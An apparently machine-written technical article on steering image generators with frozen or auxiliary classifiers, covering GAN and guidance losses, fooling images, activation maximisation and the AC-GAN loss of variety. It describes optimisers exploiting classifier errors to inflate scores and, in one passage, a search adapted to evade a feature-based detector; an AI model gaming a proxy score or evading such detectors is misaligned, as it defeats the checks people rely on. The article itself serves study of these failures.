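# Steering an image generator with a classifier, and how the loop between them can amplify the classifier's errors

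## How a classifier can steer an image generator

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "smiling". An image generator turns random numbers, sometimes with a label or a line of text, into an image. Engineers can steer the generator by having the classifier score each generated image for a wanted label, then using an optimisation procedure to change the image or the generator so that the score rises. The steering signal is either the score or its gradient, which is the direction of change that raises the score fastest.

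This kind of steering lets people generate images of a chosen class, edit one feature of a face, or look for what a classifier responds to. But a classifier fits its weights (its adjustable numbers) to real images, so it can be wrong about the new images a generator makes. The optimisation raises the classifier's score whether or not that score is right, so it can produce images that the classifier wrongly scores high. If people then use those images to train or grade another model, the errors can carry over to that model and may grow.

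### Generators, discriminators and frozen classifiers

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the best-known pairing of a generator with a scoring network, the generative adversarial network or GAN. The generator $G$ takes a latent code $z$, a list of random numbers, and outputs an image $G(z)$. The scoring network is the discriminator $D$, which outputs the probability that an image is a real one from the training set. The paper compares the pair to counterfeiters and police. In symbols, training looks for

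$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, over real images $x$ in one term and over latent codes $z$ in the other. The expression is large when $D$ gives real images a high probability and generated images a low one. Training alternates between an update to $D$ that raises the expression and an update to $G$ that lowers it. Early on there is a snag: $D$ can reject crude images with near certainty, the term containing $G$ goes almost flat, and $G$ has nothing to follow. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had $G$ maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same end point and much steeper gradients at the start.

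For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ is how likely $x$ is among real images and $p_g(x)$ how likely it is among generated ones. If the generator matches the real images perfectly, the answer is one half everywhere. Because the formula contains $p_g$, the right answer for $D$ changes each time $G$ changes, so $D$ has to keep learning.

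Unlike a discriminator, a pretrained classifier was trained earlier, on labelled photographs, with an objective that does not involve $p_g$. Yu and Wang (2023) point out in *Generator Born from Classifier* that this objective is classification accuracy, which has nothing to do with the quality of generated images. A classifier is frozen if its weights stay fixed while a generator trains, or a search runs, against it. If a discriminator wrongly accepts an odd image, its next update can correct the mistake, but a frozen classifier keeps making the same mistake throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training $G$ too much without updating $D$, since $G$ may then map many latent codes to the same image, and a frozen classifier is never updated.

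Some designs fall in between. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, in *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training*, froze several pretrained vision networks and trained a small head on top of each to tell real images from generated ones. Adding these to an ordinary discriminator improved the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on cat photographs from 6.86 to 3.98. FID measures the distance between real and generated images in the features of a pretrained network, and lower is better. When they used only the frozen networks and their heads, training diverged.

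*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) shows what can go wrong when part of the discriminator stays fixed. It uses adversarial training to turn slow text-to-image models into generators that need only one step. The discriminator reads the features of a frozen network through a random mixing, and only the heads after the mixing learn. While the mixing stayed fixed, image quality improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse, even though the discriminator still separated real from generated images by a wide margin. That margin was about 5.0 under the training mixing and about 0 when Li and colleagues swapped in a fresh random one. Real and generated images were also harder to tell apart through the training mixing than through a fresh one. The generator had, in effect, corrected the flaws that showed through the training mixing and left the rest. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 training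 steps prevented the late decline.

### The combined loss

Many systems keep the discriminator and add a frozen classifier to it. The loss, which is the number that training lowers, becomes

$$L_G = L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda \cdot \big[-\log p(y \mid G(z,y))\big]$$

Here $y$ is the wanted label and $p(y \mid G(z,y))$ is the probability the classifier gives $y$ for the generated image. The bracketed term is the cross-entropy between the wanted label and the classifier's output. If the wanted label is "dog" and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.6, the term is 0.51; at 0.99, it is 0.01. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much realism, as measured by the discriminator, training will give up for a higher classifier score.

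One training step runs as follows. The generator makes an image $x$ from a latent code and a label. The frozen classifier scores $x$, and the score gives the cross-entropy. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients layer by layer, then runs the calculation in reverse:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

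where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy and $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights. The factor $\partial L_{\text{CE}}/\partial x$ comes from passing back through every layer of the classifier to the pixels, and it gives, for each pixel, how the loss would respond to a small change. The factor $\partial x/\partial\theta$ gives how each pixel depends on each of the generator's weights. The classifier's own weights take part in the calculation but do not move. All that the classifier contributes is this list of per-pixel directions, and a direction that makes a better dog enters the update in exactly the same way as one that leads to a classifier error.

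*Feature Generating Networks for Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) used a loss of this form with a weight of 0.01. Its generator made the internal features of images instead of pixels, and its frozen classifier was a simple one fitted to real features. *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) applied the loss to whole images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with $\lambda = 8$. The FID hardly changed, from 12.43 to 12.24, but the Inception Score, which rises when a standard classifier labels the images confidently and with variety, went from 56.72 to 86.21. At resolutions of 32 by 32 pixels and below, the same term caused mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image.

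The gain in FID can be larger. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lowered FID on ImageNet from 3.98 to 2.54 by adding a separately trained classifier, with weights of a few thousandths on its term. Weights of 8 and 0.003 from different systems aren't comparable, because the GAN terms beside them have different scales. Unlike all of these systems, the auxiliary classifier GAN trains its classifier together with the discriminator.

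A frozen classifier can also give too little signal. In a toy problem with two well-separated classes on a line, Lin and colleagues found that the classifier term changed almost nothing because the classifier's predictions were already nearly certain, so its gradient was close to zero. They added random noise to the generated samples and used a classifier trained on noisy samples, which blurs the boundary between the classes. On ImageNet, this improved the best FID slightly, from 2.40 to 2.36. Discriminators have the same problem when real and generated images do not overlap at all, and *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes the same fix, adding noise to both sets.

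### Four places where the signal can act

The gradient can change more than the generator's weights. The simplest alternative is to leave out the generator and directly adjust the pixels of a photograph or random noise until the classifier gives the desired answer. Nothing constrains the pixels, so the result may not look like an image of anything.

A search can instead hold a trained generator's weights fixed and adjust the latent code. This limits the result to images the generator can make, and Yu and Wang describe such generators as a prior, a built-in preference for plausible images. To edit a real photograph, the search first finds a code that reproduces it, then moves the code in a direction that changes a feature such as the smile. The generator can still produce a strange image if the code is far from those used in training.

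Steering the generator's weights, as the combined loss does, requires a long training run but no search afterwards. Once the generator has learned one of the classifier's errors, any image it makes later can contain that error.

The remaining place is inside the sampling process of a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. Bayes' rule gives

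$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$$

The model already estimates the first term on the right, the direction towards likelier images, and a classifier supplies the second. Adding the two at each step steers an existing model towards label $y$ without retraining it. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) notes that this takes far fewer resources than training a new model. However, the classifier has to work on partly noisy images. Users usually multiply the classifier's term by a guidance scale, which corresponds to $\lambda$. *High-Fidelity Synthetic Transmission Electron Microscopy Image Generation Using Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) applies the method to microscope images of semiconductors at scales of 3, 5 and 12. Larger scales gave images closer to the wanted class but with less variety.

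Where the classifier is applied matters in practice. Sauer and colleagues found that the classifier term helped in training only at high resolution, while the diffusion work they borrowed the idea from had guided only its low-resolution model, during sampling.

### Why test accuracy does not protect the score

An image is off-distribution for a classifier when it is unlike the images the classifier learned from. High accuracy on a test set doesn't show that the classifier will be accurate on such an image, because training lowers the average error over the training images, and the test measures average accuracy over other images of the same sort. An image that is in neither set has no effect on either average. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every photograph in the test and disagree completely about a square of static.

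A classifier learns $p(\text{label} \mid \text{image})$, the probability of each label given an image, but not $p(\text{image})$, how likely the image is in the first place. It computes a raw score, or logit, for each label and converts the logits to probabilities. Adding the same number to all the logits of an image leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training never determines that number. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses this undetermined quantity to estimate $p(\text{image})$, which takes extra training.

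A classifier's weights do retain some information about $p(\text{image})$. Yu and Wang trained a generator from a classifier alone, with no images, and obtained recognisable digits and faces. They added two requirements rather than simply maximising the score. The generated images had to be ones on which the classifier's training would have converged to its present weights, and the wanted label's lead over the next-highest label had to be close to a particular value, with a penalty for leads that were too large or too small.

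Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a classifier can become almost certain of a label far from its training data. Their result covers networks built from ReLU units, a common component that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits change linearly with the input. When almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number, it eventually stays inside one region, where one logit grows faster than the others and the probability of that label tends to 1. The theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues note, because pixel values have a maximum. But in their experiments, which stayed within the permitted range, even classifiers trained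 to be unsure about noise gave high confidence to slightly altered noise. Training on the altered version of each noise image that received the highest confidence reduced the problem considerably.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that flagging images by the classifier's low confidence or unusual features tests whether the network's response is unusual, not whether the image comes from another distribution. The objection applies especially to steering, because steering raises the classifier's confidence.

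### Three sources of error

Classifier exploitation occurs when the classifier's score rises without a matching rise in the quality it was meant to measure. The errors that cause it have different sources, and different checks can catch them.

Some images score highly because of pixel patterns that mean nothing to a person. In the extreme case, the classifier confidently labels an image that looks like static. Kumari and colleagues note that discriminators can also rely on artefacts that people cannot see. One check is to score the image with a held-out classifier, meaning one not used for the steering. If the pattern depends on the details of the first network's weights, the second network may not respond to it, and the gap between the two scores is a sign that the first score may be misleading.

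Other high scores come from features that merely accompany the label. If most photographs labelled "boat" show water, then water is evidence of a boat, and a classifier that uses it will do better on the test. A generator steered by that classifier can raise the score by adding water without improving the boat. A held-out classifier helps much less here, because if it learned from similar photographs, it probably learned the same association.

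The labels may also be wrong or biased. If annotators tended to mark older faces as "unfriendly", a classifier can predict their labels perfectly and still steer a generator towards their prejudice. Adding more photographs labelled by the same annotators would not correct this. Labels from another model include that model's mistakes. For this reason, *A Generative Framework for Zero-Shot Learning with Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2019), which guides a generator with a pretrained model's guesses, calls those guesses noisy labels.

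### An example with an exact classifier

Strong steering can lead away from typical images even when the classifier makes no error at all. Let an "image" be a single number $x$, and let there be two equally common classes. Values in class −1 follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and values in class +1 follow one with mean +1 and variance 1. The exact log-odds, the logarithm of how many times likelier class +1 is than class −1, are

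$$\log \frac{p(+1 \mid x)}{p(-1 \mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2}{2} = 2x$$

The score rises without limit as $x$ grows, though the most typical member of class +1 is at $x = 1$. A value of 10 is extremely unlikely in either class, but it is far more likely in class +1 than in the other, so the classifier's high confidence is correct.

A generator would combine realism and steering by maximising $\log p(x \mid +1) + \lambda \log p(+1 \mid x)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x = 1 + 2\lambda/(1+e^{2x})$, which must be solved numerically.

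| Weight λ | Best x | Classifier's probability for +1 | Share of class +1 lying further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 88% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.17 | 91% | 43% |
| 10 | 1.68 | 97% | 25% |
| 100 | 2.46 | 99.3% | 7% |

The drift is slow because $\log p(+1 \mid x)$ can never exceed zero, so there is less and less to gain. The log-odds have no upper limit, so steering by them moves the best point further, to $x = 1 + 2\lambda$, which is 3 for $\lambda = 1$ and 21 for $\lambda = 10$.

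A small change to the example reintroduces classifier error. Each image now has a second number, $u$, that is zero in every real image of both classes. A classifier with log-odds $2x + bu$ has the same test accuracy for every value of $b$, because $u$ is always zero in the test. If training happened to leave $b$ at 10, the direction that raises the score fastest is almost entirely along $u$, with five units of change in $u$ for each unit in $x$.

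## Images made only to maximise a classifier's score

The simplest way to find out what raises a classifier's score is to freeze the classifier and search for any image that it scores highly, without a discriminator, a generator or a starting photograph. Researchers call this search activation maximisation when they use it to learn what one unit of a network responds to.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran such searches against two classifiers. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the copy they used got 42.6% of test images wrong with its top-ranked label. LeNet classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and got 0.94% wrong. The researchers had hoped the searches would produce recognisable pictures.

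### How the images were made

Most of the images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for every class. At each step it picks one of these at random, mutates it and runs the result through the classifier. If the new image scores higher than the stored image for any class, it replaces that image.

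The experiments used two ways of encoding images. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and mutate independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. One mutation of a CPPN changes many pixels together, so the images tend to have symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already bred recognisable pictures with CPPNs by choosing the ones they liked, so the encoding could produce images of real objects.

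Against LeNet, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. The direct encoding produced static, while the CPPNs produced abstract strokes, often with a vertical bar for a 1 and a horizontal bar in the lower half for a 2. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the direct encoding had a median confidence of only 21.59%, though it passed 99% for 45 classes. The CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real test photographs that it classified correctly was 86.7%, so its confidence could not be used to distinguish the CPPN patterns from those photographs.

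Gradient ascent on the pixels also produced high-scoring images. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image with a little noise added, then followed the gradient of the target class's probability until that probability reached 99.99%. The results were again mostly unrecognisable.

Many CPPN images make some sense to a viewer who knows the label. The "starfish" combines orange with a watery blue, the "baseball" is white with red stitches, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. To score highly, an image needs only the features that separate its class from the other 999. It can repeat a feature far more often than any real object would. When the researchers deleted some of the repeats, the score often fell, but only slightly.

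The search did worst on cats and dogs, for which there are two plausible reasons that the experiment does not distinguish. ImageNet has many photographs of cats and dogs, so AlexNet may have had fewer errors for the search to find. ImageNet also divides them into many breeds, and a pattern that raises the score for one spaniel breed probably raises it for others too, which holds down the probability of each.

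A held-out classifier would have caught some of the images. Two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64% of the evolved images, but both were at least 99% confident on only 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, agreed on about one image in five. That is still far above the one in a thousand expected by chance, so part of what the search found was common to both networks. Steering by the average score of three networks did not prevent the problem. Within 4,000 generations, evolution found images with an average score of at least 90% for 231 classes.

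### Adding the images to the training set

An obvious remedy is to train the classifier on these images with the right label. Nguyen and colleagues collected CPPN images that had fooled one network, added them to the training set as an extra class of "fooling images", trained a new network on the enlarged set, and ran the evolution again. This is a closed loop, since images made against one classifier train the next, but a favourable one, because people supplied correct labels.

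The MNIST experiment continued until there were fifteen networks. The second network trained on 6,000 fooling images, about as many as there were images of each digit, and each later network trained on 1,000 more, evolved against the network before it. Half of each batch came from the first generation of evolution and half from the last. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence that evolution reached was 99.99% against the original network and 97.42% against the second. It dipped to 72.52% against the fourth and 76.13% against the seventh, but never fell below 98.6% from the eighth network onwards. Error on ordinary digits stayed near 1% throughout, so the usual test would not have shown that the retraining had failed.

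On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 added fooling images, about seven times the size of an ordinary class, cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The error rate on the original test photographs stayed at 42.6%. Adding only as many fooling images as an ordinary class contains gave no protection. On MNIST, over-representing the fooling images made no difference.

The researchers suspected that the two differed because CPPN images are easy to tell from photographs but hard to tell from pen strokes. They tested this by giving the retrained ImageNet network 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, a kind it had never seen. It put 45 of them in the fooling class. The network had learned to detect the CPPN style, even in pictures that a person could recognise. Detecting that style is enough to stop a search that can only draw in it, but this is little evidence that the network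 would stop a search that draws in a different style.

### Later classifiers

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated these experiments on AlexNet and two later models still in common use, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. With the original settings, the CPPN search reached a median confidence of 91% on AlexNet (close to the old result), 52% on ResNet-50 and 79% on ViT-B/16. The direct encoding, which had done badly against AlexNet, reached 95% on ViT-B/16.

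The paper takes its name from another, much cruder search, which starts from a black image, sets one colour channel of one random pixel to a random value, and keeps the change if the score rises. After 50,000 tries per class, the median confidence was 97% on AlexNet, 98% on ResNet-50 and 99.6% on ViT-B/16, with less than 4% of the image altered. The mean was only 75% on AlexNet and 80% on ResNet-50, so the search worked less well for a fair number of classes on those models, but it was 99.4% on ViT-B/16.

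Gupta and colleagues then added a fooling class with 10,000 training images and retrained. The table gives the median confidence before and after.

| Classifier | CPPN search | Direct encoding, longer search | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% → 84.0% | 99.9% → 99.7% | 96.9% → 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% → 60.1% | 79.5% → 2.6% | 98.0% → 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% → 75.4% | 99.5% → 99.95% | 99.6% → 99.99% |

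SPOOF had three times as many tries against the retrained networks, so its "before" and "after" figures are not directly comparable. Only ResNet-50 under the direct encoding gained real protection. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, whereas the earlier ImageNet experiment, where the CPPN search fell to 11.7%, trained every layer. This difference may explain why the AlexNet row seems to contradict the earlier result, since reweighting old features may not be enough to recognise a new style. The later result is therefore weaker evidence against retraining than it first appears.

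A search can also start from a real photograph. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changed small photographs by at least a set amount while following the classifier's gradient to keep the original label. The photographs became coloured noise, but the classifier still labelled every one correctly with nearly 100% confidence. A classifier of a different design, which wasn't used to make the images, labelled 48.5% of them correctly. A trial with five people also showed a large gap between human and model accuracy.

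Random noise of the same size reduced the held-out classifier's accuracy further, to about 15%, so the altered images must have kept some trace of the object. A different network recovered about 97% of the labels on MNIST, but only about 10% on ImageNet photographs and none at larger distortions. This is fairly good news for a system that steers with one network and checks with another, at least for errors of this kind.

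Other safeguards did worse. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence flagged none of Borji's images. A detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of real photographs flagged all of them, but Borji then adapted the search to evade it without making the search less successful. Training the classifier to resist small perturbations did not help.

### Dumbbells with arms

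In *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described a different kind of error. They too began with random noise and changed it until a network recognised a chosen object. This did not work well by itself, so they added a simple prior that the image should have statistics like those of natural images, with neighbouring pixels correlated. Recognisable bananas and other objects then appeared.

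When the researchers asked for dumbbells, they got dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. They guessed that the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The arm is something that often appears with dumbbells, like the water with boats in the earlier example, rather than a meaningless pattern. A test set or a held-out classifier trained on similar photographs would therefore probably not expose the mistake. But a person looking at the generated picture can see at once that it includes an arm nobody asked for.

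The same post introduced the technique later called DeepDream. The user picks a photograph and a layer of the network, rather than a label, and the procedure strengthens whatever that layer already detects in the photograph. If part of a cloud slightly resembles a bird, the first pass makes it more like a bird, the network responds more strongly to it on the next pass, and after enough passes a detailed bird appears. Mordvintsev and colleagues used a network trained mostly on animals, so animals appeared in the clouds. The network's weights don't change during this process, and a weak, mistaken response grows only because each output becomes the next input.

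### Searching a generator's latent code

Correlated pixels are a weak description of a photograph. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a trained generator as the prior instead. The generator had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the internal features of a close relative of AlexNet, with a discriminator pushing it towards realism. The search then looked for

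$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \big( a(G(z)) - \mu \lVert z \rVert \big)$$

where $z$ is the latent code, $G(z)$ the image made from it, and $a$ the activation of the chosen unit in the classifier. The second term, with a weight $\mu$ of 0.005, keeps the code small. They also clipped each number in the code to the range that real photographs produce, which improved the images substantially. Both networks stayed frozen, and only $z$ changed.

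Because the images looked almost real, it was unclear whether they showed what the classifier had learned or only what the generator could draw. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training new classifiers on 1,000 ordinary classes plus 1,000 altered ones. For one classifier they cut the altered photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for another they swapped the colours, and for a third they blurred the photographs. They used the same generator throughout, and the images for altered classes came out cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred to match, so the classifier does shape the picture. The lawn mower image also had grass under the mower, which suggests that the lawn mower unit responds to grass.

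Other results in the same paper show how much a good generator can hide a classifier's weaknesses. Even the classes on which the classifier was least accurate gave attractive, recognisable images. A network that had memorised a tenth of the training data, and was right on only 20.2% of test photographs, also gave recognisable images, though they were worse than those from a well-trained network. Even with the prior in place, how strongly an image activated a unit did not correlate with how recognisable it was.

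### The update rule of Plug and Play Generative Networks

The images had another fault, which was that they were all much the same. For the thistle-like cardoon, every search ended in a close-up of one plant against green, like the few real photographs that score highest. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, replaced the search for the best code with a procedure that keeps moving among good ones:

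$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \epsilon_1 \big(R(z_t) - z_t\big) + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid G(z_t))}{\partial z_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term is the prior. $R$ takes a code and returns a more typical one, so $R(z_t) - z_t$ points towards codes that real photographs would have. In the best version, $R$ turns the code into an image and then extracts the features from that image. The $\epsilon_2$ term is the steering signal, the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for the wanted label $y$. The last term adds random noise so that the procedure moves between good images instead of settling on one.

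Setting $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_3$ to zero and applying the rule to pixels instead of codes reproduces the fooling images. In this account, those images come from a search that treats all images as equally likely. If $\epsilon_1$ is too large, the prior outweighs the label and the images drift towards generic scenes. The values that worked best were $10^{-5}$ for $\epsilon_1$, 1 for $\epsilon_2$ and $10^{-17}$ for $\epsilon_3$. Such a small $\epsilon_1$ is enough because the generator is already the main thing keeping the images realistic. When the researchers ran the rule on pixels with a learned prior but no generator, the images blurred and barely changed over hundreds of steps.

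The improvement was large, but the generated images still fell short of real ones. Google's Inception classifier, a separate network, assigned 59.6% of them to the intended class, compared with 76.1% of real images. Generated images within a class were also more alike than real photographs, with a mean similarity of 0.23 compared with 0.10.

The method is called "plug and play" because the classifier can be replaced. With a classifier trained on places, the same generator drew alleys and hotel rooms, neither of which was among the generator's training classes. The results were less reliable with a network that writes captions. Some images fitted the text, but Nguyen and colleagues also found unrecognisable ones that scored highly for their captions, so the prior had made fooling images rarer but had not eliminated them. They suggested that the captioning network is easily fooled and that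 the gradients from ten or more words may conflict.

### What a prior can and cannot repair

A prior changes which images the search reaches but leaves the classifier as it was, so the same patterns would still score highly if something else produced them. In the earlier example, the number $u$ is zero in every real image, but the classifier weights it heavily. Any prior that has learned that $u$ is always near zero will keep it there, and the classifier's mistake about $u$ no longer affects the images. But a prior won't remove the arm that the classifier associates with a dumbbell, because real photographs contain arms, and a better generator will only draw the arm more convincingly.

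Recent work still depends on priors to get interpretable images. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), earlier methods produced few such images on networks newer than VGG, a 2014 design. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) say that traditional methods often produce artefacts and repeated patterns. They instead guide the search with the feature statistics of real images.

A prior does not have to be a trained generator. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, searched for images that match a sentence according to CLIP, OpenAI's network for scoring how well a picture fits a text. Searching over the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns with nearly perfect scores. They then built the image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels, adjusted all the layers together, and added random shifts and noise at each step. In 100 steps,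 this produced recognisable pictures of an erupting volcano and of Cambridge on a winter night without a generator.

CLIP also gives a high score to an image in which the words of the request are written out. Lettering is common in real photographs, so a preference for natural-looking images does not exclude it. To keep the search from producing images of the written request, Fort and Whitaker had to subtract a second score, which measured how well the image matched the phrase "Optical Character Recognition".

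## The auxiliary classifier GAN and its loss of variety

The auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN, updates its classifier along with the generator, so the classifier can correct its early errors, unlike a frozen one. But the generator tends to produce only the most easily recognised members of each class, and this can happen even if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right.

### Two outputs and two losses

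Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, gave the generator a class label $c$ along with the latent code, and gave the discriminator a second output. The first output is the usual probability that an image is real, and the second is a probability for each class. Training uses two quantities:

$$L_S = \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{real} \mid x_{\text{real}})] + \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{generated} \mid x_{\text{gen}})]$$

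$$L_C = \mathbb{E}[\log P(c \mid x_{\text{real}})] + \mathbb{E}[\log P(c \mid x_{\text{gen}})]$$

$L_S$ is high when the discriminator separates real images from generated ones. $L_C$ is high when its second output predicts the right class, for real and generated images alike. Updates to the discriminator raise $L_S + L_C$, and updates to the generator raise $L_C - L_S$. The two networks therefore have opposite objectives for $L_S$ but the same objective for $L_C$, and nothing in $L_C$ penalizes generated images for being too easy to classify. Later versions usually put a weight $\lambda$ on $L_C$, and many train the classifier on real images only.

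### What a separate network measured

A single model trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes did badly, so Odena and colleagues trained 100 AC-GANs on ten classes each. Inception, a held-out classifier, gave the intended label to 10.1% of the generated images, compared with 81% of real photographs at the same resolution of 128 by 128 pixels. Shrinking the generated images to 32 by 32 lowered the 10.1% to 5.0%, so the larger images contained extra class detail. The 10.1% is not clear evidence that the generators exploited their classifiers, because each AC-GAN's classifier had to separate only ten classes, not Inception's 1,000.

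Accuracy does not measure variety, so a generator that had memorised one photograph per class would score very well. Odena and colleagues therefore also compared 100 random pairs of images within each class, using a measure of structural similarity that runs from 0 to 1. The mean was 0.18 for generated images and 0.05 for real ones. In 84.7% of the classes, the generated images were more varied than the photographs in ImageNet's least varied class. This standard is lenient, because a class could lose much of its variety and still meet it.

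Variety also fell as the number of classes grew. When the researchers trained the same model on more classes, from 10 up to 100, the generated images in the first ten classes soon became more alike than the real images in any class. The researchers had no well-supported explanation for this.

In these measurements, 74% of the classes with little variety had an Inception accuracy of 1% or less, so their images were not recognisable. This looks more like an ordinary failure of GAN training than a trade of variety for a better classifier score. The evidence that the classifier itself reduces variety came later.

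### Deriving the bias

Let $P$ be the distribution of real image-label pairs and $Q$ the distribution of generated ones, with $p$ and $q$ for their probabilities. An ideal classifier trained on real images outputs exactly $p(y \mid x)$. The classifier's part of the generator's objective is then the average of $\log p(y \mid x)$ over generated pairs, and this logarithm splits into three:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{q(x,y)} + \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + \log q(y \mid x)$$

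Averaging over $Q$ and reversing the sign gives the loss that the generator minimises:

$$-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(y \mid x)] = J - M + H_Q(Y \mid X)$$

$J$ and $M$ are both Kullback-Leibler divergences. The divergence $\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over $Q$. It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

$J$ is the divergence for image-label pairs, $\text{KL}(Q(x,y) \,\|\, P(x,y))$. A designer would want the generator to lower it, since it is zero when every image-label pair is as common in the generated data as in the real data. $M$ is the divergence for images without their labels, $\text{KL}(Q(x) \,\|\, P(x))$. It has a minus sign, which rewards a mismatch between generated and real images, and the discriminator works against that. $H_Q(Y \mid X)$ is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains once the generated image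 is known. It is zero if each image could have come from only one label.

Suppose the generator matches the data perfectly. Both divergences are then zero, their minimum, so a small change to the generator barely affects them. But the entropy falls if the generator produces slightly fewer images near the boundary between two classes, so training moves the generator away from the perfect match.

This decomposition comes from *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2022). *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2019) had already traced the loss of variety to the same entropy. It also proved that the classifier's term can distort the classes even if the generated images as a whole match the real ones. In that case, the generator gets the lowest loss by producing each image only under the label the classifier rates most likely.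 The discriminator cannot prevent this because it isn't given the label. In a test with three classes shaped like overlapping bell curves, the classes AC-GAN generated did not overlap.

### A class that loses half its images

Suppose there are only three possible images, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and two equally common classes. An image from class 1 is equally likely to be $a$ or $b$, and an image from class 2 is equally likely to be $b$ or $c$. An ideal classifier gives class 1 a probability of 1 for image $a$ and 1/2 for image $b$, since $b$ appears equally often in both classes.

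A generator that draws class 1 faithfully gets an average score of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{2} = -0.347$$

A generator that produces only $a$ gets the highest possible score, 0. Its output omits half of the class, even though the classifier made no avoidable error. A better classifier would not help, and neither would a held-out one, which would also score $a$ higher.

The discriminator does resist, because half of all real images are $b$ and it can detect that they have become rare. With an ideal discriminator and a weight $\lambda$ on the classifier's term, the best share of $b$ has an exact solution:

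| Weight λ | Share of b among generated images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 4% |

Shu, Bui and Ermon ran almost this experiment with handwritten digits in *AC-GAN Learns a Biased Distribution*. One class contained 0s and 1s, and the other contained 0s and 2s. As they raised the classifier's weight, the generator produced fewer 0s. Above a weight of 2 it produced almost none, though half of the real images were 0s.

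Trained on ordinary digits, the AC-GAN favoured 1s without serifs, because a 1 with serifs looks a little like a 2. Its samples had an Inception Score of 9.94, higher than the real digits' 9.80. Removing ambiguous digits raises the score because the remaining digits are easier to classify confidently.

Dinh, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Input Reprogramming for GAN Conditioning*, proved the bias for images that are single numbers. The two classes follow normal distributions centred on −1 and +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The generator already has the right centres and only needs to learn the standard deviation $v$. Leaving out a constant, its loss is

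$$|1 - v| + \lambda\,\Phi(-1/v)$$

where $|1-v|$ measures the distance from the real data and $\Phi(-1/v)$, from the normal distribution, is the chance that a generated number falls on the wrong side of zero. As $\lambda$ grows, the best $v$ tends to zero, which means a single image per class. At a weight of 10, the best $v$ is about 0.39.

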